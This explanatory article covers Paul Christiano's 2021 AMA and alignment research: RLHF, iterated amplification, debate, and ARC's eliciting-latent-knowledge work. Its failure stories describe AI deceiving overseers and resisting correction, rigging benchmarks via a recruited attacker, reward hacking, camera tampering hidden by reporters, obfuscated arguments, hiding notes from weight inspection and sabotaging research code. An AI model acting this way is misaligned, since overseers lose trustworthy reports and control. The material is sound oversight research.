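# Paul Christiano's 2021 "Ask Me Anything" on AI Alignment: Amplification, a New Agenda and Changed Views

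## The question session and the OpenAI work that preceded it

Paul Christiano is an American computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what the people they work for want. On 30 April and 1 May 2021 he held an "Ask Me Anything" (AMA), a public question session, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where alignment researchers discuss unfinished work. He was known at the time for a training method he had helped to make practical at the AI company OpenAI, and for a more ambitious scheme called iterated amplification, in which a person supervises a model with help from copies of that model.

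Christiano joined OpenAI in January 2017, the year he finished a doctorate in learning theory (the mathematics of what programs can learn from data), and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021) on the AI safety podcast AXRP. He left in January 2021 and started the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in March. Christiano (2021) announced the move on 27 April in *Announcing the alignment research center*, describing ARC as a non-profit for "intent alignment", his term for alignment in the sense given above. He posted the invitation to ask him anything a day later, according to the EA Forum's short biographical entry, *Paul Christiano*. It also lists a research post at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, a board seat at the research non-profit Ought and an advisory role at the funder Open Philanthropy, so he had inside knowledge of many of the organisations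 people asked him about.

About 80 questions had been posted when Christiano began answering, and the thread grew to 144 comments. People asked about ARC's hiring plans, the odds of catastrophe, his favourite mathematical object, vaccine trials and whether we live in a simulation. He had "vaguely" hoped to write something for every question but did not. The questions he left unanswered included who his best critic was and what that critic had got right, and which research of the previous five years had done most for alignment. Answers to those two would have shown how he weighed other people's work against his own. LessWrong's moderators "curated" the thread, meaning that they picked it out for readers' attention. The moderator who announced the choice could not recall the site doing that for an AMA before, and liked that the thread included fragments of ideas that might otherwise not have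 been properly written up for a long time.

### Learning from human comparisons

The method from OpenAI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Suppose someone asks a language model to explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue, and the model produces two answers. Answer A is a correct paragraph about the scattering of light at different wavelengths. Answer B is two sentences about sunlight being a mix of colours and the air bouncing the blue part around the most. A human reads both and picks B. After many thousands of such choices, engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It gives every answer a score r, and the usual formula turns a difference in scores into a probability:

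P(human prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(B) − r(A))))

If two answers have equal scores, each should win half the time, and if B leads by two points, it should win about 88% of the time. The engineers then adjust the language model by trial and error so that its answers score higher.

If B in this example contained a mistake that the human did not notice, B would still win, and the language model would learn to make that kind of mistake. Christiano knew about this weakness from the start. He saw RLHF as a first step towards iterated amplification and related methods, because they also learn from slow, expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on such judgements was impractical. In the AMA he defended the basic approach against inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer people's values from their behaviour. He thought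 that "you might as well just ask people" whether an outcome is good, and then put the effort into helping them give better answers.

The work went more slowly than he planned. He had considered starting with synthetic feedback, in which a program plays the part of the human judge, but his manager Dario Amodei persuaded him to use real people from the start. This work led to the 2017 paper *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. METR, an AI evaluation group that began inside ARC, credits him with leading the research in its profile *Paul Christiano*. He then hoped to have RLHF working on language models by mid-2018 and a first amplification prototype by the end of that year, but both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Geoffrey Irving, who joined in 2017, built up the language model team and finished its first RLHF project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind,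 Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it looked ready for products.

### Why he left, and why he still recommended the job

One questioner asked why several people, including Amodei, had left OpenAI within a few months of each other. Christiano said in *AMA* that he left mainly to work on "conceptual/theoretical issues in alignment". He had always expected to return to that kind of work and did not think OpenAI was the best place for it. He would probably have moved sooner if Irving's departure had not left him managing the team.

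Christiano declined to speak for the others who had left OpenAI, but granted that the timing of his own departure was "not a complete coincidence". Many of the colleagues he talked to had gone, which made staying less useful and conversations outside the company more so. The departures had also shaken up safety work at OpenAI, so it felt like a good time to hand over his team, though he added that he might be rationalising this last reason.

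The second half of Christiano's answer came close to recruiting for OpenAI, and the first half was not a complaint about the company. He wanted strong teams at the leading labs to apply the best known alignment methods to the most advanced models. He argued that if alignment is only moderately hard, the likely way to fail is sloppy work "during crunch time", and a team that has practised on real models is the best protection. If alignment is very hard and needs big new ideas, somebody still has to test those ideas and put them into use, and the same teams are the natural candidates. He had spent much of his time at OpenAI trying to start such an effort. It continued under Jan Leike, and Christiano was still "tentatively" enthusiastic about it from the outside, though he warned that he was less informed than a few months earlier. He named DeepMind and Google as reasonable alternatives.

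The argument is good, but it covers only the benefits. A team that makes the newest models behave better also makes them easier to sell.

### Did RLHF speed up dangerous AI?

When asked which work he was proudest of, Christiano named two candidates: making RLHF more practical and getting people at OpenAI excited about it, and the line of theory that led to iterated amplification and then to an understanding of its limits. In another answer, he imagined that computing power suddenly became so plentiful that the labs had dangerous models earlier than expected. He thought they would want to use something like RLHF with the best human evaluations they could get, and that their staff's existing familiarity with the method would help.

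Another questioner asked him to imagine that a century had passed and his research had clearly done harm, and to explain what had happened. He gave five possibilities, roughly from most to least plausible. He might have crowded out people who would have done better work, argued people into wrong conclusions, lent respectability to irresponsible projects, or made people worry too little. The fifth was that his alignment work "significantly hastens the arrival of catastrophically risky AI", either because nobody can build a powerful system without such techniques or because the techniques make building one look profitable. He also thought his work was far more likely to turn out not to matter than to turn out harmful.

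Daniel Filan, the AXRP host, was more worried about this. He said that people who set out to build AI for good reasons may already have done something very bad for the world, and that alignment researchers, who work in the same territory, should watch for large harms. Christiano replied that even if he tried full-time to push AI forward, he would be a small part of that effort, whereas he was a much larger part of the alignment work that would go undone if the field moved faster. He concluded that the harm had to be small next to the benefit, unless alignment work was not helping at all, in which case he would have better reasons to stop.

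Another commenter thought this was the wrong way to count. The commenter argued that if people worried about AI safety are broadly right, they have probably noticed some important features of AI development that the rest of the field has missed, and that a few people who are early and correct can influence a field as much as a far larger number who are not. The commenter added that Christiano sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to other machine learning researchers. Christiano did not reply to this in the thread.

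OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in November 2022, and the question was no longer hypothetical. Two months later, in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) gave his reasons for the work of 2017 to 2020 and said he still stood behind it. He argued that RLHF had so far mattered little to the labs' profits, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway as it came to matter more. Holding it back would also have done harm, he argued, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly. He added that researchers needed the simple method before they could study how it fails or build anything better.

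In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had made him one of the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not one of the top ten. He also guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. That effect is small, but large for one person in a field of many thousands, so his estimates lend some support to the 2021 commenter's point about headcounts.

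Readers of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought the effect was much larger. One of them estimated that ChatGPT had the same impact as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited RLHF with at least half of it. Christiano answered that ChatGPT had caught on because anyone could use it and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought a version trained only on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect. The two were closer on the total than their tone suggested. Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion figure once it was clear that it came out of some $200 to $500 billion of yearly spending. He estimated that without the release of ChatGPT advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later, while the reader estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

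They disagreed more stubbornly about what RLHF itself had contributed, and the evidence on both sides is poor because it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Christiano pointed to two successive OpenAI models, the first tuned on outputs that human reviewers had rated highly and the second with RLHF, and to comparisons that found only a modest improvement. The reader pointed to Sydney, a notoriously erratic early Bing chatbot that Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF. But the two OpenAI models may also have differed in their training data, and another participant thought Microsoft had done a bad job even by the standards of the simpler method.

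Another reader argued that the RLHF work achieved nothing if others would have developed the method anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they would not have. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that one has to weigh harms against benefits before calling the total negative. This answers the objection, but doing the work sooner also advances capabilities sooner, so its value depends on what the field did with the time it gained. Christiano had expected the more advanced methods that build on RLHF to start giving interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and he was off by about two orders of magnitude in model size. He acknowledged that researchers could have waited and worked in the meantime on ideas better suited to small models, and he found this the most compelling argument against the value of the work. It considerably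 weakens the case for developing RLHF early, though it does not show that RLHF did net harm.

### How much weight the answers can bear

Christiano acknowledged that he wrote his replies quickly. He said the session took about a full working day, which would come to about six minutes for each of the 80 questions. In an answer about other people's theoretical research, some of which he did not know well, he warned that all his thoughts in the AMA were "half-baked". He described one set of probabilities as "made up on the spot". When one of his estimates implied that advanced AI would arrive much sooner than he normally believed, he attributed the gap mostly to not having thought about it enough.

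He also left inconsistencies in his answers "to give a sense for stability". After giving a date for the arrival of transformative AI, he remarked that it was probably not the number he had given the last time somebody asked in the thread. This is more useful to a reader than tidied figures, because the spread between two hasty answers gives a rough idea of how firmly he held either. It also means that a single percentage from the AMA, or the difference between two of them, is not reliable enough to support an argument.

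His general positions were probably steadier than his numbers. When asked whether his 2018 and 2019 appearances on the *80,000 Hours* podcast still reflected his views, he guessed that he would now disagree with about 5% of what he had said and feel ambivalent about another 5%. He added that he did not really remember what he had said, so the figure is only an impression. His answers about his own decisions, such as why he left OpenAI and what he had hoped RLHF would lead to, deserve the most trust because he was reporting rather than estimating.

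Christiano has since headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He has also returned to ARC, where his profile at MATS, a research training programme, lists him as executive director (MATS, *Paul Christiano*). On 9 September 2026, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee because he now saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term and believed the company could do a good deal to reduce it.

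## Iterated amplification: how it works and where it fell short

A questioner asked Christiano about his main research mistake. He answered that he had regretted it basically every time he "shied away from a solution because it feels like cheating". The most important case was imitation learning, which trains a model to do what a person would do in the same situation. He dismissed it between 2012 and 2014, when he also gave up on machine learning approaches altogether. He saw the mistake only when he tried to write down more carefully why imitation was a "non-solution".

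Training a model to imitate a decent person avoids the need to define good behavior, but the model will be only about as capable as that person. It may be faster and cheaper, but it won't find a drug that no human could find, and a rival developer who trains a model directly on results might get one that does. To compete, the first developer needs a model that imitates something more capable than a person and just as trustworthy.

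Christiano's favourite among his own blog posts describes "approval-directed agents", which choose whatever action their overseer would rate highest after thinking it over, instead of pursuing a goal of their own. Such an agent is only as good as the ratings, and an overseer who doesn't understand what the agent is doing will rate badly. Christiano tried to fix this with iterated amplification, in which the model helps its overseer. In 2021 he still thought the post on approval-directed agents had put him on a much better path, although he "didn't really understand where the difficulties were" when he wrote it.

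### From one person to 364

Suppose a city wants to know whether to replace an old bridge. A person, H, splits the question into three: how long the bridge will stay safe, what a new one would cost, and how the work would affect traffic. Three copies of the current model, X, each answer one part. H reads their answers and writes an answer to the original question. Engineers collect many such questions with their final answers and train X to give the final answer without helpers, a step called distillation. Then H starts again with three copies of the improved X.

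*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes how training should proceed. At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and X learns only the simple answers that H can give alone. Once X can give those answers, H can use them to handle slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer too. At every point the team of H and the copies of X is modestly smarter than a single copy, so X always has something better to learn from.

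If training worked perfectly, the first round would give a model as good as one person. The second would give a model as good as a person with three helpers, or four people in all. The sixth would give a model as good as a tree of 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 people, with 243 of them answering the smallest questions, five levels below the original. At ten minutes each, those people would need about 61 hours in total. The distilled model answers in one go, and H never has to read more than three sub-answers at a time.

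Letting the tree grow without limit gives HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a human who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. Nobody could build HCH, but it is the ideal the trained model should approximate, so whether amplification is safe depends partly on whether HCH would give good answers, which isn't obvious. If each of the 243 people at the bottom is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only about 9%. The people higher up therefore have to notice bad answers or manage without them.

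In his 2018 80,000 Hours interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano hoped that each round would preserve alignment and that the overseer would always stay smarter than the model in training. By the end of training, the human's role becomes "kind of minimal", and a few copies of the model act as the overseer.

### Toy problems and whole novels

In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues mainly tested whether this kind of training is stable and efficient. There was reason to doubt it, because the only standard in amplification is the way H splits questions and combines answers. The game-playing program AlphaZero learns in a similar loop, with a search through possible moves in place of the human team, but the rules of Go determine who wins.

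The researchers chose five artificial problems. In one, the model sees a fixed reshuffling of 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after up to 64 repeats. A natural way to split the question is to ask where the item is after 32 repeats, and then where another 32 would take it. In another, the model must find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. A hand-written program took the role of H, and a second model learned to imitate it so that the researchers could use the program less often.

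X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification took only tens of thousands of demonstrations of how to split a question and combine the answers to its parts. If that gap carries over to real work, a human expert could provide enough demonstrations but not enough correct answers. But Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that, because they used a program in place of the human, the experiments did not show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

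Christiano's old team at OpenAI used a similar process with real people in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers used versions of GPT-3 that could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 words, so they had to cut every novel into pieces. The model summarised each piece, then summarised the summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, until a single summary covered the whole book. The researchers also gave it summaries of earlier passages so that it could follow the plot.

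Human labellers first wrote summaries for the model to copy and then chose between pairs of its attempts, as in RLHF. They worked from the passage or the lower-level summaries, so they didn't have to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that each piece of training data would have cost over 50 times as much if a labeller had needed to read the whole book to produce it.

The summaries matched human-written ones for about 5% of books. Most included important events but left out important details or missed the broader context. The best human summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* runs from his school days in Hawaii to the presidency, while the fully trained model's best summary starts with his election in 2008. A model trained only to copy human examples introduced someone called Laura, who has breast cancer, without explaining who she was.

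Some of these faults are to be expected when a book is summarised in pieces. A detail in chapter 2 that matters only because of chapter 30 looks unimportant to whoever summarises chapter 2, and anyone working only from that summary can't recover it. The project did show that people can usefully supervise work they haven't read in full. But it split the books by a fixed rule, which left the hardest part of amplification untested, and Wu and colleagues called it an open question how far natural tasks can be split. The method is now obsolete for summarising novels, since current models can read a whole one at once.

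### What no tree of people can reproduce

In the AMA, Christiano wrote of "getting a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification" but did not list them. The best clue in the thread is epistemic competitiveness, the requirement that whoever oversees a model can use all of the model's knowledge. When someone asked which important ideas still lacked a public write-up, he called this one his favourite, though he said that was because it was so central to his own thinking.

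His 2020 essay *Inaccessible Information* helps explain why the requirement is so hard to meet. Suppose engineers train a model to predict what Alice will say next. They can check its predictions against what she actually says. To predict well, the model may form a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking. But nobody can check an answer to the question "What is Alice thinking?", so the engineers have no direct way to train the model to answer it truthfully.

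Suppose engineers train a network on sensor readings from 100,000 bridges until it predicts very well which ones will fail. It may rely on patterns that no engineer has a name for. A tree of people can look at the readings and reason from physics, but they can only reach conclusions that people can get to in small, understandable steps. A large enough tree could even carry out the network's training by hand, one multiplication per person, and end up with the same predictions, but nobody in the tree would understand them any better.

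The developer must then either restrict the model to conclusions that the tree can support, and lose to less careful competitors, or let it act on knowledge that its overseers cannot assess. Christiano had described this choice in the 2018 interview, using the example of an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and justifies it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The humans can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse, which means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

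How much this matters depends on how alien the knowledge of AI systems turns out to be. In the AMA, Christiano said this was one of the main disagreements between alignment researchers. People may be able to follow what the systems are doing with some effort, or it may soon be completely beyond them. He noticed that researchers who preferred experiments tended to be more optimistic. If they are right, amplification could work well for a long time. Christiano also expected that if labs suddenly had risky models, the existing discussion of amplification and debate would moderately help them use AI to evaluate AI. But he wanted a method that would not depend on the optimists being right, and the limits of amplification led him to the work that became eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

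In the AMA, Christiano said he did not think "Amp(GPT-7)" would work, but his objection was to the model's size and had little to do with amplification. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human who answers a question with access to a model M. The questioner who brought up Amp(GPT-7) used the term more loosely, for a much larger GPT model with additions such as bureaucracies made of many copies. Human language contains patterns that a better model could learn and noise that no model can predict. Christiano guessed that what a model nine orders of magnitude bigger than GPT-3 had left to learn would be "overwhelmingly noise", which would make further training a very expensive way to improve. The questioner replied that the "Amp" was the interesting part, not the "7", and Christiano did not respond.

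### Would the human do as asked?

Another questioner worried that H would not always try to answer the question, because every person cares about some things more than the task in front of them. A model that predicts H really well would also learn when H gets bored or frustrated, and when H thinks that answering is a waste of an opportunity. If an altruistic H with enormous computing power received a trivial question, H might send back something more valuable to the world than the answer, or even deceive whoever asked, for that person's own good. The questioner doubted that anyone could find an H who would never put something else ahead of the task, least of all among the rational and altruistic people one would most want to amplify. A faithful copy of such a person would do whatever it thought best, so it would not reliably answer questions.

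Christiano did not think this was a major issue. He described H as a process that a company runs, with contractors, managers, and discussions about difficult cases, rather than "some human isolated from the world". The company keeps collecting human data on the kinds of questions that matter. If the model's outputs started to tempt or threaten the contractors, their employers would notice, flag those outputs and coach the staff. He also thought that H makes few value judgements, since it mostly helps to construct a process that responds sensibly to evidence. He accepted that sloppy or biased work could make answers worse, but he thought this was very different from creating a system that pursues its own aims. He was more concerned that a model under heavy optimisation might produce outputs that lead H to behave badly, and he thought H's motives were a small part of that problem.

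The questioner found this very helpful but still felt there was a significant issue. The engineers want to convey a task, but they actually convey the output of people trying to convey it. A capable model might work out what those people are like from the pattern of their mistakes. If some of them would rather do something else and answer honestly only to avoid being removed from the project, the model is learning from deceptive people. The questioner planned to state the worry more precisely and conceded that it might disappear on closer examination.

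Christiano's reply is convincing for the early rounds, when contractors do much of the work and managers can watch them, but weaker for the late rounds. He says the human has a minimal role by then, so most of the "human" judgements in the tree come from copies of a model predicting what H would do, on questions no contractor has seen.

### Debate and the argument nobody can check

Debate grew out of the same concern. Two AI systems defend opposing answers before a human judge, and engineers train them to win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate*. Later projects started from that paper, including the research agenda in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. According to Christiano and colleagues' amplification paper, the main difference between the two methods is that in amplification an independent copy of the model answers each sub-question,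 whereas in debate the answers come from debaters who each have a position to defend.

This can save the judge a lot of work. If one debater claims that the bridge is safe, the other can pick out the sub-answer it thinks is wrong, then the wrong part of that sub-answer, and so on. After five steps the judge has to settle only one of the 243 small questions at the bottom. But the critic has to know where the mistake is. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described what happens when it doesn't, which they called the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater produces an argument of 100 plausible steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side can tell which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false and still have only a 1% chance of identifying the flawed step. The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because a correct argument of 100 steps looks the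 same. Epistemic competitiveness fails here much as it does in amplification, because the honest debater knows something that it can't break down into parts a human could check.

Irving has since worked on a protocol that should rule out obfuscated arguments under certain conditions. One is stability, which roughly means that small errors in the sub-answers do not overturn the conclusion. Irving also stresses the condition that the first debater "knows how to correctly answer claims" that come up. Without it, he explains, a mathematical trick could satisfy the stability condition by making independent evidence appear for any problem. Knowing how to answer correctly is a demanding requirement, because obfuscated arguments do the most damage when a model has the right answer but cannot justify it.

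The problem of obfuscated arguments was still open in 2025. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for an AI trained by debate. Its requirements include a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees that training explores enough possible behaviour.

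Experiments have not settled much. Irving thinks that most studies since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and wants datasets that test for them. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), in *[Research Note] Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, tried using debate to distinguish sound AI research code from subtly sabotaged code. Debate gave little or no benefit over a single AI judge. They did better with a method closer to amplification, in which many agents each investigate one narrow kind of sabotage. It raised the chance of ranking a sabotaged project as more suspicious than a clean one by about nine percentage points, but this was within the noise. The work is ongoing, so it is only weak evidence against debate and even weaker evidence for splitting the task.

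In August 2026 Irving, by then chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, debated the oversight of stronger models for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about alignment. They began by taking turns to state beliefs, holding up a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying that aligning superhuman AI is beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. A better debate protocol would not settle this disagreement, which is also about whether institutions would use the protocol properly.

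Christiano's position in late 2026 seems to fall between theirs. He expects that better graders, and fixes for models that exploit flaws in their tests, will help for the next few generations of models. But according to Patel's summary of their November interview, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves.

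## The new agenda: an alignment algorithm that should work on paper

Christiano founded ARC to look for a method that would still work when a model knows things its overseers cannot check. In the AMA, he described a two-step plan. ARC would first look for an algorithm, or at least ideas towards one, that worked well in practice, could be adopted by labs immediately, and would leave them much better placed for later alignment problems. It would then encourage labs to use the algorithm by publishing it, talking to people at labs, consulting for them, and advising anyone pressing labs to take alignment seriously. If labs were slow to adopt it, alignment researchers would at least have a proposal they all felt good about. Later, ARC might also advise labs on when to deploy a model.

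He expected to hire about two researchers in 2021 and, if things went well, to double ARC's size every one to two years.

Christiano thought his biggest disagreement with the people around him was about whether anyone could find a method of aligning powerful systems that, on paper, had no apparent reason to fail. He put the chance at about 50-50. He said his colleagues doubted it would happen but were excited for him to try. Another questioner asked how many major ideas people still needed before they could reliably build human-level AI without a catastrophe. His median was somewhere between 10 and 20, with significant probability on zero and on very high numbers.

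### Looking for stories of failure

Christiano had explained his way of working in March 2021, a few weeks before the AMA. He wanted to rule out "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ways of avoiding this depend on what neural networks happen to learn, which may change as the networks grow. Christiano wanted a method that would work whatever they learned. He would propose an algorithm and then look for any plausible story in which it produced an egregiously misaligned AI, or one too weak to compete. When he found one, he would fill in the details to see whether it held together. A single story that did was enough for him to change the algorithm or think of a new one.

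Suppose a company wants an AI to design a computing cluster. The AI predicts what the company's cameras and benchmarks will show after each possible plan, people rate the predictions, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. One plan includes an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker, who corrupts the benchmarks. The predicted results look excellent, so this plan gets the best rating. Christiano didn't know whether or when something like this would happen, but he couldn't rule it out from what he knew about the world, so training on human ratings failed the test.

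Iterated amplification failed this test too, and the next candidate was imitative generalisation. People, with the help of AI assistants, would search for a model of the world that they could understand and that also predicted the data well. In Christiano's failure story, a network learns to predict everything by simulating atoms. To match the network's predictions, the people's model must include all the facts about atoms. Adding statements about what the atoms mean in human terms makes the model longer without improving its predictions, so the search leaves them out.

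He then noticed that the story contradicted itself, because a computer can't simulate every atom of a world that includes the computer. But the difficulty came back when he replaced the atoms with a description that was merely alien to people, so he returned to improving or replacing the algorithm.

Working this way is fast, because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. If every algorithm failed, Christiano hoped to learn why, perhaps by finding a simple case in which misalignment looked inevitable. He did not expect a proof of safety, and he thought practical work would eventually dwarf the theory even if the theory succeeded.

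Some readers thought he had set himself an impossible task. One objected to his calling egregious misalignment a strange way to fail, arguing that it happens by default if one optimises hard for almost anything and that nobody could yet sketch a program that avoids it. Christiano compared it to insecure software, which is also the default but comes from avoidable mistakes. If he wrote some code and it began searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he would feel that something preventable had gone wrong. He admitted that his optimism came largely from such intuitions. His estimate in March had been 25 to 50%, so the 50-50 he gave in the AMA was at the top of that range.

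Another reader pointed out that attackers have broken cryptographic systems that researchers had proved secure. Christiano replied that such proofs usually exclude only some kinds of attack, and theorists can easily describe others. He acknowledged he might become more pessimistic if he went through concrete cases. The reply is fair to cryptographers but not very reassuring about AI, since a superhuman system could do great damage through one failure that nobody had thought to exclude.

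### Starting where mistakes are cheap

Christiano began with an easier version of the problem. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), he called a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so developers can keep collecting data and retraining the AI before its mistakes add up to anything irreversible. For example, if an AI that approves parking permits starts making mistakes because the applications have changed, the city loses a little money until the AI is retrained.

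He also gave a mathematical version. Let ρ be the most that one bad decision can cost, k the number of decisions the AI makes before its developers can retrain it, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned AI, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

If a bad permit costs at most $10 and retraining lags by 100 decisions, the bound is $1 million over a million decisions, or $1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions it is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. The average loss keeps shrinking because the AI continues to learn. But if a single decision could end civilisation, ρ would be as large as everything at stake and the bound would be useless.

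When stakes are low, the main task is to find a good objective, a way of scoring the AI's decisions that reflects what people want. Christiano expected this to require "knowing what the model knows", which should also help prevent sudden catastrophes. He could define the low-stakes problem precisely but did not yet know how to formulate the problem of catastrophes.

Low stakes do not make the world safe. Christiano imagined a society with so many safeguards that any big change would have to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people could not understand what the AI systems were doing, things could still get steadily worse.

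In the AMA someone asked whether any part of alignment counted as solved. Christiano didn't think so. He offered one possible exception, where decisions are low-stakes and the AIs are "weak relative to humans", but said even this was not quite solved. The second condition makes the problem much easier, because people can usually judge the work of a system weaker than they are. A later reader of *Low stakes alignment* declared that newer techniques had mostly solved the whole low-stakes problem. That seems premature, because developers are still trying to stop models from exploiting flaws in their tests.

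### Two reporters and a diamond

Training a bigger model on more varied data fixes some failures. When asked what had changed his mind in recent months, Christiano said he had come to think that models that "tell me what I want to hear" made up a larger share of the failures that would remain. In December 2021, ARC built a research problem around these models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu.

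Its main example is a diamond in a vault. An AI controls the vault's doors and machinery, and a camera films the diamond. Engineers train a network, the predictor, to predict what the camera will show after any sequence of commands. They then search for commands that lead to footage people like, with the diamond in its place. But a thief could take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage would still look right, even though the predictor may represent the theft internally in order to predict what the camera will show.

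So the engineers add a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on, say, 10,000 cases in which people are sure of the answer. A reporter could get all of them right either by translating the predictor's calculations into plain language or by saying what a person watching the footage would believe. The two methods give different answers only in cases like the photograph, where the first gives "no" and the second gives "yes". Those cases are missing from the training data because people would label them wrongly.

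One proposed fix is to penalise complicated reporters. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so looking up the answer ought to be simpler than simulating a person's reasoning about a video. The counterexample is a predictor that doesn't represent the world in terms of diamonds. A reporter that looks up the answer then needs a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, and the dictionary grows as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, while the model of human beliefs can stay the same size. If the dictionary takes 10 million numbers to write down and the model of human beliefs takes 5 million, the penalty wrongly selects the reporter that simulates the person.

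Another fix is to give the people who label the data better tools, including AI assistants, so that they recognise more kinds of tampering. This helps until the predictor understands a trick that the assisted people don't, because a reporter can also learn to imitate assisted people. The counterexamples show that nothing in these training methods rules out the wrong reporter, but not that real networks would learn it. That possibility was enough for Christiano to reject the methods.

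This unsolved problem came up again in December 2022, when Christiano debated Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, over Slack. Alfour asked how AI supervisors could judge dangerous plans that were unlike anything in their training. Christiano replied that the planner and the supervisor would be parts of the same network and see the same data, so whatever made the planner more capable should improve the supervisor too. He added that his research was about the exception, in which the planner implicitly understands something that the supervisor doesn't use when answering questions. This exception is the problem of the diamond, so his reassurance depended partly on research he had not finished.

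Alfour argued more broadly that alignment researchers get too little feedback. Their concepts are abstract, and people are bad at breaking such concepts into testable parts. Systems may also change once they leave the lab. For instance, a model that keeps notes on the internet could store ideas where tools that inspect its weights (the numbers it learned in training) would miss them.

Christiano thought feedback was much easier to get. Researchers can almost certainly reproduce reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted, and measure whether a remedy works. He gave better than even odds that they could do the same for deliberate deception by models, if it turns out to be a problem. If a method depends on understanding a model's internals, researchers can try it first on models too weak to cause a catastrophe.

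He conceded more on Alfour's last worry, that well-behaved models could become parts of a larger system that nobody controls. He agreed that a model with even a pencil and paper can do kinds of thinking that don't happen inside the model, and that such a system could disempower people without any internal representation of doing so. He broadly accepted that RLHF and tools for inspecting models would not help much with this.

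### From proofs to estimates

ARC's later research is about predicting how often a network will misbehave. The strictest approach is formal verification, which tries to prove that a network behaves acceptably on every input in some range. Christiano had become less hopeful about it by the time of the AMA. He had learned that a simple method, interval bound propagation, did as well as other methods at proving that small changes to a network's input would not disrupt its output. For example, given a pixel whose brightness lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the method calculates how far the resulting numbers could vary at each layer of the network. If such a simple method could compete, the others were probably not addressing the hard parts of the problem. He also knew of no promising new ideas, though he had not checked his conclusion with researchers in the field. He still wanted more theoretical work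 on verification, if only to show which approaches were dead ends.

In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed heuristic arguments as a weaker alternative to proof. These arguments treat quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a connection. For example, about one number in 14 near a million is prime. If n being prime were unrelated to n + 2 being prime, both would be prime about once in 191 tries. But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate to about one in 95. A similar correction for multiples of 3 brings it to one in 127, and further corrections move it towards about one in 145. Mathematicians have never proved that there are infinitely many such pairs of primes, but this kind of estimate matches their frequency very well. The paper set out what a general method for such arguments should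 achieve and left finding one as an open problem.

ARC hoped to apply the idea to the vault. If engineers could explain why the diamond appears on camera in ordinary cases, they could raise an alarm when it appeared for some other reason. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

*Competing with sampling* explains that in 2025 ARC took up the more concrete goal of predicting a network's outputs better than random testing, which means running the network on random inputs. Random testing is poor at finding rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. ARC's researchers had already worked on estimating such small probabilities, and the talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using a model's internals did better than random testing. The researchers then moved to simpler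 networks and conjectured that such methods can always do at least as well as random testing, a claim they call the matching sampling principle.

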